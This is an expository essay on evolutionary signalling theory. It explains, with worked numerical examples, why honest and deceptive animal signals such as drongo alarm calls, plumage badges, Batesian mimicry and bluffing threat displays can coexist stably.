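# Stable mixtures of honest and deceptive signalling

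## Signalling games, honesty and deception

Signalling theory studies how a signaller changes a receiver's behaviour by sending a signal about something the receiver cannot observe directly. Both evolutionary biologists and economists work on it. Its central problem is to explain why many signals are honest even though signallers would often gain from false ones. Some signalling systems settle into a mixture in which most signals are true, some are false, and receivers continue to respond.

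The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives alarm calls when it sees predators, and meerkats that hear the calls run for cover. Drongos also give these calls when there is no predator and a meerkat has just caught something worth eating. When the meerkat runs, the drongo swoops in and takes the food. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019) classifies this as deception in the biological sense, whether or not the drongo intends to plant a false belief.

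It isn't obvious why a mixture of honest and false signals should last. A drongo that steals food from meerkats with false alarm calls eats better than one that doesn't, so false calling ought to spread. But each false call makes the alarm less reliable, and at some point a meerkat does better by ignoring it. Once meerkats ignore the alarm, false calls no longer get drongos any food.

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, trace the puzzle to the level at which natural selection acts. Early students of animal behaviour often assumed that behaviour evolves for the good of the group, which would make signalling a cooperative exchange of true reports. If selection works mainly on individuals, signallers should lie whenever lying benefits them and receivers should listen only when listening benefits them, so both the honesty of signals and the survival of signalling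 need explaining. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs concluded in 1978 that signallers manipulate receivers and that any information passing between them is probably false. Another biologist, Amotz Zahavi, was arguing the opposite, that signals have to be honest to survive at all, but the drongo fits neither view very well.

### The signalling game

Researchers usually study this problem with a small game. Hurd's version, in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games* (1995), has the fewest possible parts and is the easiest to follow.

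Chance first makes the signaller one of two types. A high type is one to whom the receiver would want to respond, such as a healthy suitor or a strong rival; a low type is one to whom it would not. The signaller knows its type and the receiver does not. The signaller then sends one of two signals, say green plumage or dull plumage. The receiver sees the plumage, though not the type behind it, and accepts or rejects the suitor. Last come the payoffs, which in biology means effects on survival and reproduction. The receiver gains by accepting a high type and loses by accepting a low one. Signallers of both types want acceptance, and green plumage may cost them something, perhaps more for one type than for the other. (The drongo's game has the same shape, except that the hidden fact concerns the surroundings: there is a predator or there isn't.)

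The signaller chooses one signal to send if high and one to send if low, which gives it four possible plans. The receiver also has four, since it chooses a response to green and a response to dull. Only four of the sixteen pairings involve communication, where the signal varies by type and the response varies by signal, and those four differ only in their labels.

To find out which pairing of signal and response would last, biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade by natural selection. Running at every alarm call is an ESS for meerkats if enough of the calls are true, because a rare meerkat that stayed put would keep more of its food but die sooner. The payoff of a behaviour often depends on how common it is, which makes selection frequency-dependent. False alarm calls, for example, benefit the caller most while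 they are rare and other meerkats still trust the call.

Frequency-dependent selection can maintain two behaviours in a population in two ways. In a mixed strategy, each individual varies its behaviour with fixed probabilities, as when every drongo calls falsely on one opportunity in five. In a polymorphism, fixed shares of the population each behave one way, as when one drongo in five always calls falsely and the others never do. Meerkats hear the same proportion of false calls in both cases, so an observer cannot distinguish the two by counting calls alone.

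An equilibrium of the whole game is a pair of plans, one for each side, such that neither side gains by changing its own plan alone. Game theorists sort these equilibria by how much the signal reveals:

- In a separating equilibrium it reveals the type fully. All high males grow green plumage, no low male does, and a female who sees green knows what she is getting.
- In a pooling equilibrium it reveals nothing. Every male grows green plumage, or none does, and the female might as well not look.
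- In a hybrid equilibrium it reveals the type in part, because some low types signal like high types. Green plumage improves the odds that a male is of high quality without settling the matter.

In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) use the term "semipooling" for equilibria in which different types may send identical signals.

Two easily confused numbers describe a partly honest state. The lying rate is the fraction of low types that send the high type's signal, and the false share is the fraction of all such signals that are false. Suppose that 60 of 100 males are high types and 40 are low, and that all the high males and 10 of the low ones grow green plumage. The lying rate is then 10 in 40, or one quarter, and the false share is 10 in 70, or one seventh. If 80 of the 100 males were low types and the lying rate stayed at one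 quarter, 20 low males and 20 high males would be green, and the false share would rise to one half.

### The handicap principle and its correction

Zahavi's argument for honesty began in 1975 with ornaments like the peacock's tail. He proposed that such a tail evolved because it burdens its owner, since a male that survives despite it has passed a test that a weaker male would fail. He later widened the idea into the handicap principle, the claim that signals in general are reliable because sending them is a burden. According to *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), the idea remained very controversial until 1990, when a mathematical model appeared to vindicate it.

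Grafen (1990) developed that model in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. A male has a true quality that females cannot see, and he chooses a level of advertising that they can. Females estimate his quality from his advertising, and they lose fitness whenever the estimate is too high or too low. The male's fitness rises with the estimate and falls with the advertising. The crucial assumption is that advertising hurts worse males more, relative to what a higher estimate is worth to them. In Grafen's worked example, a male's chance of survival is his quality raised to a power that increases with his advertising. Going from power one to power two lowers that chance from 0.8 to 0.64 for a male of quality 0.8, a loss of a fifth, and from 0.4 to 0.16 for a male of quality 0.4, a loss of three fifths.

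Under these conditions Grafen proved that an evolutionarily stable state exists in which better males advertise more and females infer every male's quality exactly. He then argued in reverse, starting from a stable signalling system in which better males advertise more. Females will have adjusted to read the signal correctly, so the signal is honest. If a male advertised a little more, females would rate him more highly. Since he doesn't, the fitness cost of the extra advertising must be at least as large as the benefit. Because better males advertise more, the extra cost must be lower for them. Grafen concluded that any character that signals quality must be a handicap, meaning that it is honest, costly, and costlier for worse males.

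The middle term of that conclusion, that honest signals must be costly, turned out to be wrong as a general claim. Hurd's small game shows why with very little algebra. Call the value of acceptance V, the cost of the green plumage to a high type C_H, and its cost to a low type C_L. A high male grows the plumage if V is greater than C_H. A low male refrains if C_L is greater than V. Honest signalling therefore needs

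C_L > V > C_H

and nothing else. Let acceptance be worth 10, and let the plumage cost a low male 12 and a high male 3. A low male who lied would end up 2 worse off, so he stays dull. If the high male's cost drops from 3 to 0, the low male's sums do not change and the system stays honest. It stays honest even at minus 1, if the plumage happens to help a healthy male to fly. But leave the high male's cost at 3 and lower the low male's from 12 to 8, and every low male gains 2 by lying. The high males are still paying for their signal, and it no longer keeps anyone honest. What deters a lie is the cost of the lie, which in an honest population nobody pays.

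Hurd thought that cost-free signals were unlikely where types and signals vary continuously, as in Grafen's model. Lachmann and colleagues showed that they are possible there too. In their toy example, signalling any quality up to one's true quality is free and signalling above it is lethal, so everybody tells the truth at no cost. They also proved that a smooth cost curve can have the same effect, provided that it stays almost flat below the honest level and climbs steeply around it. Such a curve may not always exist in nature. If begging endangers a nestling because predators hear it, the danger is the same for a hungry chick as for a full one, so honest begging has a cost. It stays honest because food is worth more to the hungry chick. But receivers can create steep costs themselves. A male sparrow's dark bib costs little to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs overstate their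 strength. Biologists call this a conventional signal, meaning one that costs almost nothing to produce and whose meaning depends on how receivers react.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general version of the result. Stability requires that a signaller's fitness peak at the honest signal. This condition constrains the slope and curvature of the cost function at that signal, but not its value. The cost to an honest signaller can therefore be large, zero or negative without affecting whether honesty is stable.

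Biologists still disagree about how much of Zahavi's handicap principle survives. Penn and Számadó want to retire it, and they argue that Grafen misread his own model, in which males invest efficiently and waste nothing. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, accept that the general principle fails but defend a narrower handicap hypothesis. They argue that honesty can be stable where signalling reduces the payoff more for the types that receivers want to avoid, and that the amount honest signallers lose by signalling can vary. Much of the disagreement is about the name. Both sides accept that honesty lasts when nobody gains by deviating from it, so false signals should appear wherever somebody does gain.

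### What biologists mean by deception

Biologists mostly use a functional definition of deception, which, unlike the ordinary one, does not require an intention to mislead. Searcy and Nowicki call an act deceptive when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal had its usual meaning, but that meaning is false on this occasion. The drongo's call meets this definition because the meerkat flees, which would be right if a predator were near, and the drongo gets a meal, but there is no predator. The costs and benefits would be the same whether or not the bird could form an intention, so Searcy and Nowicki treat the question of animal minds as largely irrelevant to theirs. In a signalling game, a deceptive signal is one that low types send to get the response meant for high types. A bluff is a deceptive signal of strength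 in a contest.

Deception requires that the signaller benefit, which distinguishes it from error. If a bird mistakes a falling branch for a hawk, calls, and gains nothing when its neighbours scatter, its call is an error. Searcy and Nowicki also do not generally count silence as deception. An animal that calls only when it has found more food than it can eat still reliably signals large finds, even though its neighbours would like to hear about small ones too.

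Misleading cues differ from deceptive signals. A cue is a trait that others use as a source of information although it did not evolve for that purpose. Body size can be a cue, and a large animal with a hidden illness may mislead a rival by its size alone without sending any signal. The anglerfish is a harder case because its worm-like lure seems to form a typical mixture of honest and deceptive signals, with a few false worms among many real ones and fish that keep biting. Grafen excludes it because real worms do not wriggle in order to tell fish where they are, so the anglerfish is exploiting a cue rather than counterfeiting an honest signal.

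Philosophers dispute the definition of deception. Several of those whom Birch surveys require that the receiver come to harm, and some add that the signal must have false content. Searcy and Nowicki do not require harm, but their definition depends on what the signal "means", and Birch objects that fleeing would also be an appropriate response to an alarm call if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming. On his own definition, a deceptive signaller exploits the receiver by eliciting behaviour that would benefit the receiver in a different type of situation, and that the receiver performs only because the signal makes that situation more probable. The definitions classify some cases differently, such as that of the pied babbler, a bird whose adults lead fledglings away from predators with a call that the fledglings associate with food. They hardly differ in the basic signalling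 game, where a low type that gets the response gains by it and the receiver loses.

### How true and false signals can coexist

Grafen recognised that his proof of honesty allowed for some cheating. Receivers keep responding to a signal only if doing so benefits them on average, so the proof strictly shows only that signals are honest on average. A signal sent by only one type is therefore always honest, but when two types send the same signal, the receiver has to treat them alike, and one type may benefit from being mistaken for the other.

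For Searcy and Nowicki, a signal is honest on average if the receiver does better by assessing it than by ignoring it. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) asserts that signals can persist without being honest even on average. Both claims can be true if Searcy and Nowicki are measuring payoffs and Számadó, Zachar and Penn are counting signals, because an alarm that is false more often than true may still be worth heeding when the true ones save lives. The belief threshold is the smallest fraction of true signals at which the receiver still does better on average by responding, and it can be well below one half.

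A stable mixture of honest and deceptive signalling can arise in three ways. First, a particular class of signaller may lie. Grafen imagined adding to his population a second group of males who lose much less by advertising than other males of the same quality. They advertise more than their quality warrants, females discount the signal to allow for them, and the cheats impose what he called "a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal". If the group grows too large, the system breaks down. Second, the payoff from lying may fall as lying spreads. Low types then move towards the point where lying and telling the truth have equal payoffs, and the population stays there, as a mixed strategy or as a polymorphism. Third, signallers and receivers may both mix. Low types lie just often enough that receivers do equally well by responding or not, and receivers respond just often enough that low types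 do equally well by lying or telling the truth, so neither side gains by changing.

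## How many false signals receivers will put up with

All three routes to a stable mixture require receivers to keep responding even though some signals are false. How many false signals they will tolerate depends on how much they gain from a correct response and how much they lose from a mistake.

### The belief threshold

Let G be the amount a receiver gains by responding to a true signal, and L the amount it loses by responding to a false one, each compared with not responding. In the plumage game, a female who accepts a green male gains G if he is a high type and loses L if he is a low one. If a fraction f of the green males are high types, accepting a green male earns her on average

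fG − (1 − f)L

Accepting pays as long as this is not negative. Rearranging gives the belief threshold t:

f ≥ t = L/(G + L)

t depends only on the ratio of L to G. If the loss from a mistake equals the gain from a correct response, t is 0.5. If the loss is four times the gain, t is 0.8, because one bad mate cancels the gain from four good ones.

The threshold caps the false share at 1 − t, which is 20% when t is 0.8. The cap on the lying rate takes one more step, because it also depends on how common low types are. Let p be the frequency of high types, assume that all of them send the signal, and let x be the lying rate. The fraction of true signals is then p/(p + (1 − p)x). Setting this equal to t and solving for x gives the highest lying rate that receivers tolerate:

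x_max = p(1 − t)/((1 − p)t)

Since (1 − t)/t equals G/L, this simplifies to pG/((1 − p)L). At the limit, receivers' total gain from high types, pG, equals their total loss to liars, (1 − p)xL.

If half of 200 males are high types, all the high types are green, and L = 4G, females can tolerate up to 25 green males among the 100 low types, a lying rate of 25%. These 25 liars make up 20% of the 125 green males. Females gain 100G from the high males and lose 25 × 4G, also 100G, to the liars. With one more green low male, a female would do better to reject all green males.

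The formula gives a ceiling. Where the lying rate settles beneath it depends on what low types gain and pay when they lie.

### Rare high types and cheap mistakes

If only 40 of the 200 males are high types and the stakes stay the same, females still tolerate a false share of 20%, but that now means 10 liars among 160 low males, a lying rate of about 6%. If high types make up a tenth of the population, the tolerable lying rate falls below 3%. Females would therefore tolerate a lying rate of 10% in the evenly split population, but not where only a fifth of the males are high types.

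When high types are very common, the formula gives a lying rate of one or more. At p = 0.8, with the same stakes, a female would break even by accepting every male without looking at his plumage, and at higher p she would profit. She still does better by looking, as long as the lying rate is below 100%. All the high males are green, so a dull male is certainly a low type, and refusing him saves her L.

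The threshold drops below one half whenever a correct response benefits the receiver more than a mistaken one harms it. A meerkat that runs from a false alarm loses a meal, but running from a real predator may save its life. Suppose the benefit of a correct flight is 19 times the loss from a needless one, so that t is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose also that a predator is near on 10 out of 1,000 occasions and that drongos always call on those ten. They can then call falsely on 190 of the other 990 occasions before the meerkats would do better to ignore them. The lying rate is 19%, and 190 of the 200 alarms, or 95%, are false. Searcy and Nowicki also conclude that deceptive signals can outnumber honest ones if an honest signal is valuable enough to the receiver and a false one does little enough harm.

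### Several kinds of signaller

The threshold explains how receivers can tolerate liars, but not why there are any liars in a system that the handicap principle was supposed to keep honest. In 1993, the biologist Rufus Johnstone and Grafen argued that signals need to be honest only on average to be stable, and that the handicap principle cannot entirely rule out dishonesty if signallers use several different strategies at equilibrium.

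The reasoning starts from the receiver, as in Grafen's 1990 paper. A receiver that sees only the signal has to treat everyone who sends it alike, so at best it can judge their average correctly.

A strategy here is a rule that assigns a level of advertising to each quality. All the males in Grafen's original model follow one rule, so a female who is right about the average quality at each level is right about every male. With two rules in the population, males of different quality can advertise at the same level. If nine tenths of the males at some level have quality 0.8, and the remaining tenth belong to another class and have quality 0.5, their average quality is 0.77. A female who rates them all at the average underrates the better males by 0.03, which is the tax on meaning that Grafen described, and overrates the others by 0.27. The mixture is stable if neither class could do better by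 advertising at another level, given how females rate each level, and if females could not do better by rating males differently.

In Grafen's sketch, the classes of signaller differ in what a signal costs them. Searcy and Nowicki add that they may instead differ in how much they gain from a response, and that age, history or physiological state could produce either difference. The difference need not be permanent, since the same animal might benefit from cheating on a few occasions and being honest on the rest.

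Johnstone and Grafen showed formally, by ESS analysis, that dishonesty can persist when signallers follow more than one strategy. The plumage game shows how. As before, acceptance is worth 10 and green plumage costs a high male 3 and an ordinary low male 12. Suppose it costs a few favoured low males only 8. High males then gain 7 by growing it and favoured low males gain 2, while an ordinary low male would lose 2 and so stays dull. If 200 males include 100 high types, 80 ordinary low types and 20 favoured low types, 20 of the 120 green males are false, a false share of 17%. With L equal to 4G the limit is 20%, so females go on accepting green males. No male gains by changing his plumage and no female gains by changing her response. With 30 favoured males instead of 20, the false share would be 23%, and females who always accepted green males would lose. Either signalling would stop or females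 would accept green males only some of the time.

Grafen thought that Batesian mimicry fitted this scheme. In Batesian mimicry an edible species has the bright warning colours of a poisonous one, and predators avoid both. The predators are the receivers, and brightness is the signal. To explain why not every edible species is bright, Grafen argued that brightness must be a disadvantage in other parts of an animal's life, for example because other predators are not put off by it. An edible species will be bright if the predators that avoid bright prey matter a great deal to it and the others matter little. For the signal to survive, poisonous species must on average be better placed to be bright than edible ones, and the mimics are exceptions to that pattern. Grafen also noticed that nothing guarantees this pattern. It may hold by chance, and where it does not hold, warning colours do not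 evolve.

Johnstone and Grafen concluded that signalling will almost never be perfectly honest. The strength of this conclusion depends on the kind of signal. When there are only two signals, small differences among signallers do not make the signals dishonest, and a low male whose plumage cost 11 instead of 12 would still stay dull. When signals vary continuously, even a slight difference in cost shifts a male's best level of advertising, so males of unequal quality end up at the same level. Some blurring is then hard to avoid, because animals of the same quality are unlikely to have exactly the same costs.

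The argument also holds only if the favoured class stays small. In the plumage example, a favoured low male earns 2 and an ordinary low male earns nothing. If sons inherited this advantage, favoured males would multiply at the expense of ordinary low ones until the share of false signals reached the limit. They stay a minority only if something else holds them back, such as a disadvantage elsewhere in life, or if their advantage comes from an accident of upbringing and is not inherited. Grafen expected cost differences unrelated to quality to arise more often between species than within one, so mimicry is a more likely case than courtship.

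### Misreading a signal

Receivers can also respond wrongly to true signals. Johnstone and Grafen examined this in 1992, in a model where receivers perceive signals with error. A female might see a male's display as stronger or weaker than it is, and an error function describes how likely each misperception is. They showed that for a wide range of error functions the signalling system must still be honest at equilibrium, and they inferred that perceptual error is unlikely to threaten the handicap principle. Models with error can also include features that models of perfect perception leave out, such as traits that make an animal's quality easier or harder to see. Although perceptual error does not by itself make signallers dishonest, Johnstone and Grafen also found that differences among signallers can.

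A female who mistakes a dull male for a green one and accepts him loses L, just as she would with a liar. Misreading therefore lowers the rate of lying she can tolerate. In the earlier example of 100 high and 100 low males with L equal to 4G, females could tolerate 25 low mates for every 100 high ones. If they also mistake one dull male in ten for green, and never mistake a green male for dull, the lying rate they can tolerate falls from 25% to just under 17%. With 16 green low males, for example, they would also accept about 8 of the 84 dull ones, for a total of about 24. Over generations, females could evolve sharper eyes, which would reduce misreading but would not help them detect a low male whose plumage really is green.

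The two problems overlap when honest and false signals differ slightly. Searcy and Nowicki describe this case with signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on noisy evidence. Suppose that high-quality males sing more intensely on average than low-quality males but that the ranges overlap. A female can set a cutoff and respond only to songs above it. Raising the cutoff admits fewer low-quality males but turns away more high-quality ones, so no cutoff minimises both mistakes. The best cutoff, like the belief threshold, depends on how common the two kinds are and on the payoffs. A song exactly at the best cutoff comes from a high-quality male with probability t. If accepting a poor mate does little harm and missing a good one does a lot, the best cutoff is low, which the biologist Haven Wiley called "adaptive gullibility". But in many of the natural systems that Searcy and Nowicki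 examine, the honest and deceptive signals appear to be identical, in which case no cutoff can separate them.

Errors may also affect which signals evolve. *Some Mistakes Go Unpunished* (2011) starts from an earlier finding that perceptual error can turn a graded signal into an all-or-nothing one, and derives the same outcome for receivers with only two possible responses, such as attacking or not, or mating or not. This makes the two-signal game more realistic than it first seems. It also means that signallers of rather different quality will often send the same signal without deceiving anyone, because the receiver would want to respond to all of them.

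### The price of checking

So far a receiver could only respond to a signal or ignore it, but often it can also check the signal by prolonging the encounter or testing the signaller. In *The corruption of honest signalling*, Dawkins and Guilford (1991) argue that dishonesty gets into many systems because checking takes time and effort and can be dangerous. A red deer stag that wants an honest measure of a rival's strength has to make him roar at his full rate, which requires roaring just as hard himself, and both may end up exhausted. A female who samples a male's song repertoire loses time for other things, and one who sits beside a calling frog shares his danger from predators. If the extra information isn't worth that much, both sides do better with a less demanding and less reliable signal. Dawkins and Guilford therefore expected conventional signals, such as the plumage badges of many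 birds, to replace demanding displays and to bring considerable cheating with them.

Receivers still check signals sometimes, which Dawkins and Guilford call probing. Probing benefits them more when cheats are common, so cheats do well only while they are rare. In the plumage game, suppose a female can learn a green male's true type by watching him, which lowers her payoff by K. If she always watches, she never accepts a low male and earns fG − K on average. If she trusts every green male, she earns fG − (1 − f)L. Watching is therefore better once the false share, 1 − f, exceeds K/L. With L at 4G and K at 0.4G, females should trust green males while fewer than 10% of them are false and start checking above that. A low male who grows green plumage gains nothing from a female who checks, so lying stops benefiting him at about half the 20% false share that the belief threshold allows. If K equals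 G, checking would not beat trusting until the false share passed 25%. Females would already have stopped responding at 20%, so the belief threshold alone sets the limit.

This also explains why alarm calls are so easy to abuse. A meerkat that stops to look for the predator may be caught, and a needless run does it little harm, so it runs when it hears a call.

Dawkins and Guilford cite the biologist Sievert Rohwer's finding that flocking birds were more likely to respect one another's status badges in less intense contests, such as those over scattered food, than in contests over clumped food. This fits their account because a clump is worth more, so finding out whether a rival is bluffing is worth more too. The finding is suggestive, but it does not establish how many of the badges were false. Their case for widespread cheating is verbal, and they predict that cheats will be at a low frequency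 without specifying how low.

### What "honest on average" can mean

Biologists use "honest on average" for at least three different conditions: most signals are true, signallers are of higher quality on average than non-signallers, or responding benefits the receiver on average. A signalling system can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another, as three invented cases show.

| Case | Most signals are true | Senders are better on average than non-senders | Responding pays on average |
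|---|---|---|---|
| Half the males are high types, 40% of low males are green, and the threshold is 80% | Yes, 71% | Yes | No |
| A predator is near on 1% of occasions, drongos call falsely on 15% of the others, and the threshold is 5% | No, 6% | Yes | Yes |
| Nine males in ten are high types, every male is green, and the threshold is 80% | Yes, 90% | There are no non-senders | Yes, but so does accepting every male unseen |

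The first case meets the two conditions that are easiest to check in the field, but it is not stable because females lose by accepting green males. In the third case, females gain by accepting green males but learn nothing from the green. Searcy and Nowicki's criterion excludes this case because it requires receivers to do better by assessing the signal than by ignoring it and responding to everybody or to nobody, whichever is better for them.

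Grafen's argument supports only this criterion, because it starts from the fact that receivers are not selected to stop attending, which depends on their payoffs. He suggested that signalling might stay honest on average because only a minority of signallers benefit from cheating, or because they benefit from it only on a minority of occasions. Both can be true while most signals are false, as in the drongo example, where the lying rate is 19%. Neither has to be true, though. If meerkats respond as long as at least 5% of alarms are true, and a predator is near on 4 occasions in 100, they will put up with false alarms on 76 of the other 96.

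His discussion of mimicry relies on comparing senders with non-senders. Bright prey, he wrote, must be nastier on average than dull prey, or predators would not respect the colours. This condition is necessary, since a signal that does not separate better from worse is no use to anyone, but it is not sufficient. If bright prey were poisonous 10% of the time and dull prey 2%, a predator might still do better to eat both.

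### Whether signals must be honest on average

Számadó and colleagues claim that signals can persist even if they are not honest on average. They present this as a correction to the common view that dishonest signals will spread until receivers ignore them and communication breaks down. They cite three earlier papers by Számadó (2000, 2008 and 2017) in support of their claim. *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023) makes the same claim and gives more of the reasoning behind it.

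Számadó and colleagues complain partly about emphasis. They say theorists have too often depicted cheating as rare and marginal, and their examples include Johnstone and Grafen's 1993 paper and the work of Searcy and Nowicki. The charge fits Searcy and Nowicki poorly, since their 2005 book allows for deceptive signals that outnumber honest ones. As evidence that cheating is not marginal, Számadó and colleagues point to mimicry, including edible prey that resemble poisonous prey, males that pass as females, and predators that imitate the mating signals of their victims. They explain all of these by trade-offs, arguing that honesty lasts when signallers of different quality face different trade-offs, and that dishonesty evolves when the trade-offs are the same or nearly so. If a wing pattern has the same drawbacks for edible and toxic butterflies and protects them equally well, both can have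 it.

The claim is correct if it means only that most signals need not be true, and the belief threshold is enough to prove it. Suppose that eating a toxic butterfly is nine times as bad for a bird as missing an edible one. The bird then does better to avoid the pattern as long as more than one patterned butterfly in ten is toxic, so mimics can outnumber their models by almost nine to one. Dawkins and Guilford wrote that Batesian mimics exist at low frequencies because testing the pattern is bad for birds. The arithmetic suggests the weaker conclusion that a pattern can have more mimics when its model is more toxic.

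The claim is harder to defend if it means that senders need not be better on average than non-senders. If the two species faced exactly the same trade-offs, every butterfly of both would have the pattern, and a bird could not use it to tell which ones were toxic. The bird might avoid them all if enough were toxic, but it would do that without the pattern too. Equal trade-offs between the two species therefore explain how mimics arise, but the signal survives because other edible insects lack the pattern, which makes a patterned insect more likely to be toxic than a plain one.

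If the claim is read as denying that receivers must benefit on average from responding, it would overturn the ESS argument. A rare receiver that ignored the signal would do better if responding were harmful on average, and its descendants would take over. The 2023 paper does not contradict this. Its argument is about which signallers can bear the burden of a signal, with little on what receivers gain from responding, and its examples are consistent with receivers benefiting overall. A male firefly that flies towards a flash sometimes meets a predatory female of another species that imitates females of his own, as Searcy and Nowicki recount, but a male that ignored every flash would never mate.

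Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, allow one exception. Signals may carry no reliable information if they exploit a sensory bias, meaning a responsiveness that receivers already have for some other reason. If females approach anything orange because ripe fruit is orange, males may evolve orange spots that are unrelated to their quality. A female might keep responding to the spots even if this harmed her, because she could not ignore orange on males without also ignoring it on fruit. Approaching orange things would benefit her overall because of the fruit, even though approaching orange males would not. Searcy and Nowicki expect signals to be reliable on average at evolutionary equilibrium, by which time females in this example would have learned or evolved to tell males from fruit.

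## Bluffing by weak fighters in threat displays

Receivers' payoffs limit how common lying can be, but in a contest lying can settle far below that limit because the receiver of a false threat may be able to injure the bluffer. When two animals want the same burrow or piece of food, each gains if the other believes it is strong. If a display of strength takes no effort and carries no risk, a weak animal can give it as easily as a strong one. Early game theorists therefore doubted that rivals could exchange reliable information during a fight, as Számadó (2017) recounts in *When honesty and cheating pay off*.

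The biologist Magnus Enquist published the first counterexample in 1985. Penn and Számadó report that he distinguished signals that differ because of performance from signals that differ because of choice. The calls of toads and stags reveal body size, presumably because a small animal is anatomically unable to produce a large animal's call, and game theory isn't needed to explain why these calls are reliable. Enquist was concerned with signals that every animal is equally able to give.

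### Enquist's game

Two animals compete for a prize they cannot share. Each is either weak or strong and knows its own strength but not its rival's. A strong animal always beats a weak one, and two animals of equal strength are equally likely to win. Each animal shows signal A or signal B at the same time as its rival. Both signals are free, and either type of animal can show either one. After seeing the other's signal, each animal can flee, attack, or attack conditionally, which means waiting and attacking only if the rival stays.

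Enquist examined the following honest strategy:

- A strong animal shows A. If the rival also shows A, it attacks at once. If the rival shows B, it waits for the rival to leave and attacks only if the rival stays.
- A weak animal shows B. If the rival shows A, it leaves. If the rival also shows B, it attacks.

When every animal follows this strategy, only animals of equal strength fight. A strong animal that meets a weak one takes the prize without fighting, and the weak one, which would have lost, leaves unhurt.

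A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A. If its rival shows B, the bluffer waits for it to leave. An honest weak rival does leave, so the bluffer wins a prize it would otherwise have had to fight for. If the rival shows A, the bluffer tries to leave. But a strong animal gives rivals time to leave only if they show B. It takes a rival that shows A for its equal and attacks immediately, before the bluffer can get away. An animal that shows B therefore gives up the prize to stronger rivals but can leave safely.

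Call the prize V, the cost to each animal of a fight between two weak ones C, and the loss to a bluffer whom a strong rival attacks F. In an otherwise honest population, a weak animal can expect these payoffs:

| Weak animal's plan | Against a strong rival | Against an honest weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | V/2 − C |
| Bluff | −F | V |

If weak animals have frequency q, an honest one earns q(V/2 − C) on average and a rare bluffer earns qV − (1 − q)F. Bluffing does worse when

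(1 − q)F > q(V/2 + C)

For example, if the prize is worth 12, a fight between two weak animals harms each by 4, and half the animals are weak, an honest weak animal gains 1 on average. A bluffer gains 6 − F/2, where F is the harm it suffers when it meets a strong opponent, so bluffing does worse than honesty if F is greater than 10. If a bluffer could always escape unharmed, F would be zero and bluffing would always do better. Enquist's free signals are therefore reliable only because a bluffer that retreats too late can be hurt.

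The deterrent to bluffing also depends on strong animals attacking without delay. If a strong animal waited to see whether a rival showing A would leave, a bluffer could always slip away. In an honest population, every rival showing A is strong and about to attack, and an animal that waits while the other strikes is slightly worse off than if it had attacked at once. Strong animals therefore attack immediately to protect themselves against other strong animals, and the harm to bluffers is a side effect. Without that small disadvantage to waiting, the deterrent would disappear.

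### Other ways to cheat

Enquist left the small costs of waiting and of chasing a fleeing rival implicit. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, made them explicit and checked the honest strategy against every alternative, assuming that weak and strong animals are equally common. Only three alternatives do better than honesty under some payoffs. The first is bluffing, and Hurd's condition for preventing it is the one above with q at one half. The second is to show B and then flee from everybody, which fails as long as the prize is worth fighting an equal for. The third, which Hurd calls the Trojan strategy, is for a strong animal to show B and then attack. It wins as often as an honest strong animal, but it has to fight weak rivals that would have left if it had shown A, so it does worse whenever beating a weak rival has any cost.

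Hurd also extended the game from two classes of strength to any number of equally common ones. The weakest animal can then pretend to be the strongest, and every rival below the top class believes it and leaves. With N classes, an attack by a top-class rival must do the liar more than (N − 3/2)V + C in harm to deter the lie. With a prize V of 12 and a C of 4, this threshold is 10 for two classes, as before, but 46 for five. With five classes, the liar meets a top-class rival only one time in five, so the attack must be much more harmful to outweigh the prizes it wins from the others. A deterrent that is sufficient when animals signal only weak or strong may therefore be too small when they signal finer differences in strength.

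In this game, a costly threat display does not keep weak animals out more effectively, although the handicap principle suggests it would. Suppose that beating a weak rival costs a strong animal 2. Showing A instead of B saves that cost only when the rival is weak, which is half the time, so showing A is worth 1 on average. If the display costs more than that, strong animals do better by showing B and fighting. A weak animal gains more when a strong rival recognises it correctly, because it avoids a beating. Hurd found that a moderately costly signal can then be stable only as a sign of weakness, with strong animals using the free one. He concluded that signals of fighting ability will either be conventional or cost weaker animals more.

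### How bluffers and honest weak animals coexist

If F is 8, the condition for honesty fails. The first bluffer gains 12 half the time and loses 8 the other half, an average gain of 2, while honest weak animals average 1. Bluffing therefore spreads, but Szabolcs Számadó showed in 2000 that honest and bluffing weak animals can coexist in stable proportions.

A simplified version of the game shows how this works. Bluffers profit from honest weak rivals, who give up the prize to them. As bluffers multiply, there are fewer honest weak rivals left, and the number of strong rivals stays the same. Let x be the lying rate, the fraction of weak animals that bluff. Assume for now that when two bluffers meet, both leave and neither gains anything. An honest weak animal gives way to a bluffer and also gains nothing, so its average payoff is

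q(1 − x)(V/2 − C)

A bluffer's average payoff is

q(1 − x)V − (1 − q)F

The first term in the bluffer's payoff shrinks as x rises, but the loss to strong rivals does not. Bluffing and honesty earn the same when

x = 1 − (1 − q)F/(q(V/2 + C))

With V at 12, C at 4, F at 8 and q at one half, the lying rate is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. In a population of 100 animals, 50 are strong, 40 are weak and honest, and 10 are weak and bluff. Sixty animals show A, and ten of them, or one sixth, are bluffing.

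If the lying rate falls to 10%, bluffers earn 1.4 and honest weak animals 0.9, so bluffing becomes more common. If it rises to 30%, bluffers earn 0.2 and honest weak animals 0.7, so bluffing becomes rarer. At 20% both earn 0.8, less than the 1 that weak animals would earn if they were all honest. Bluffing still spreads when it is rare because each bluffer earns more than an honest weak animal, but this advantage disappears as bluffing becomes more common.

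Számadó pointed out that this lying rate can arise from a polymorphism or a mixed strategy, and the algebra is the same for both. A biologist could distinguish them by following the same animals through several contests, since only a polymorphism would include habitual bluffers.

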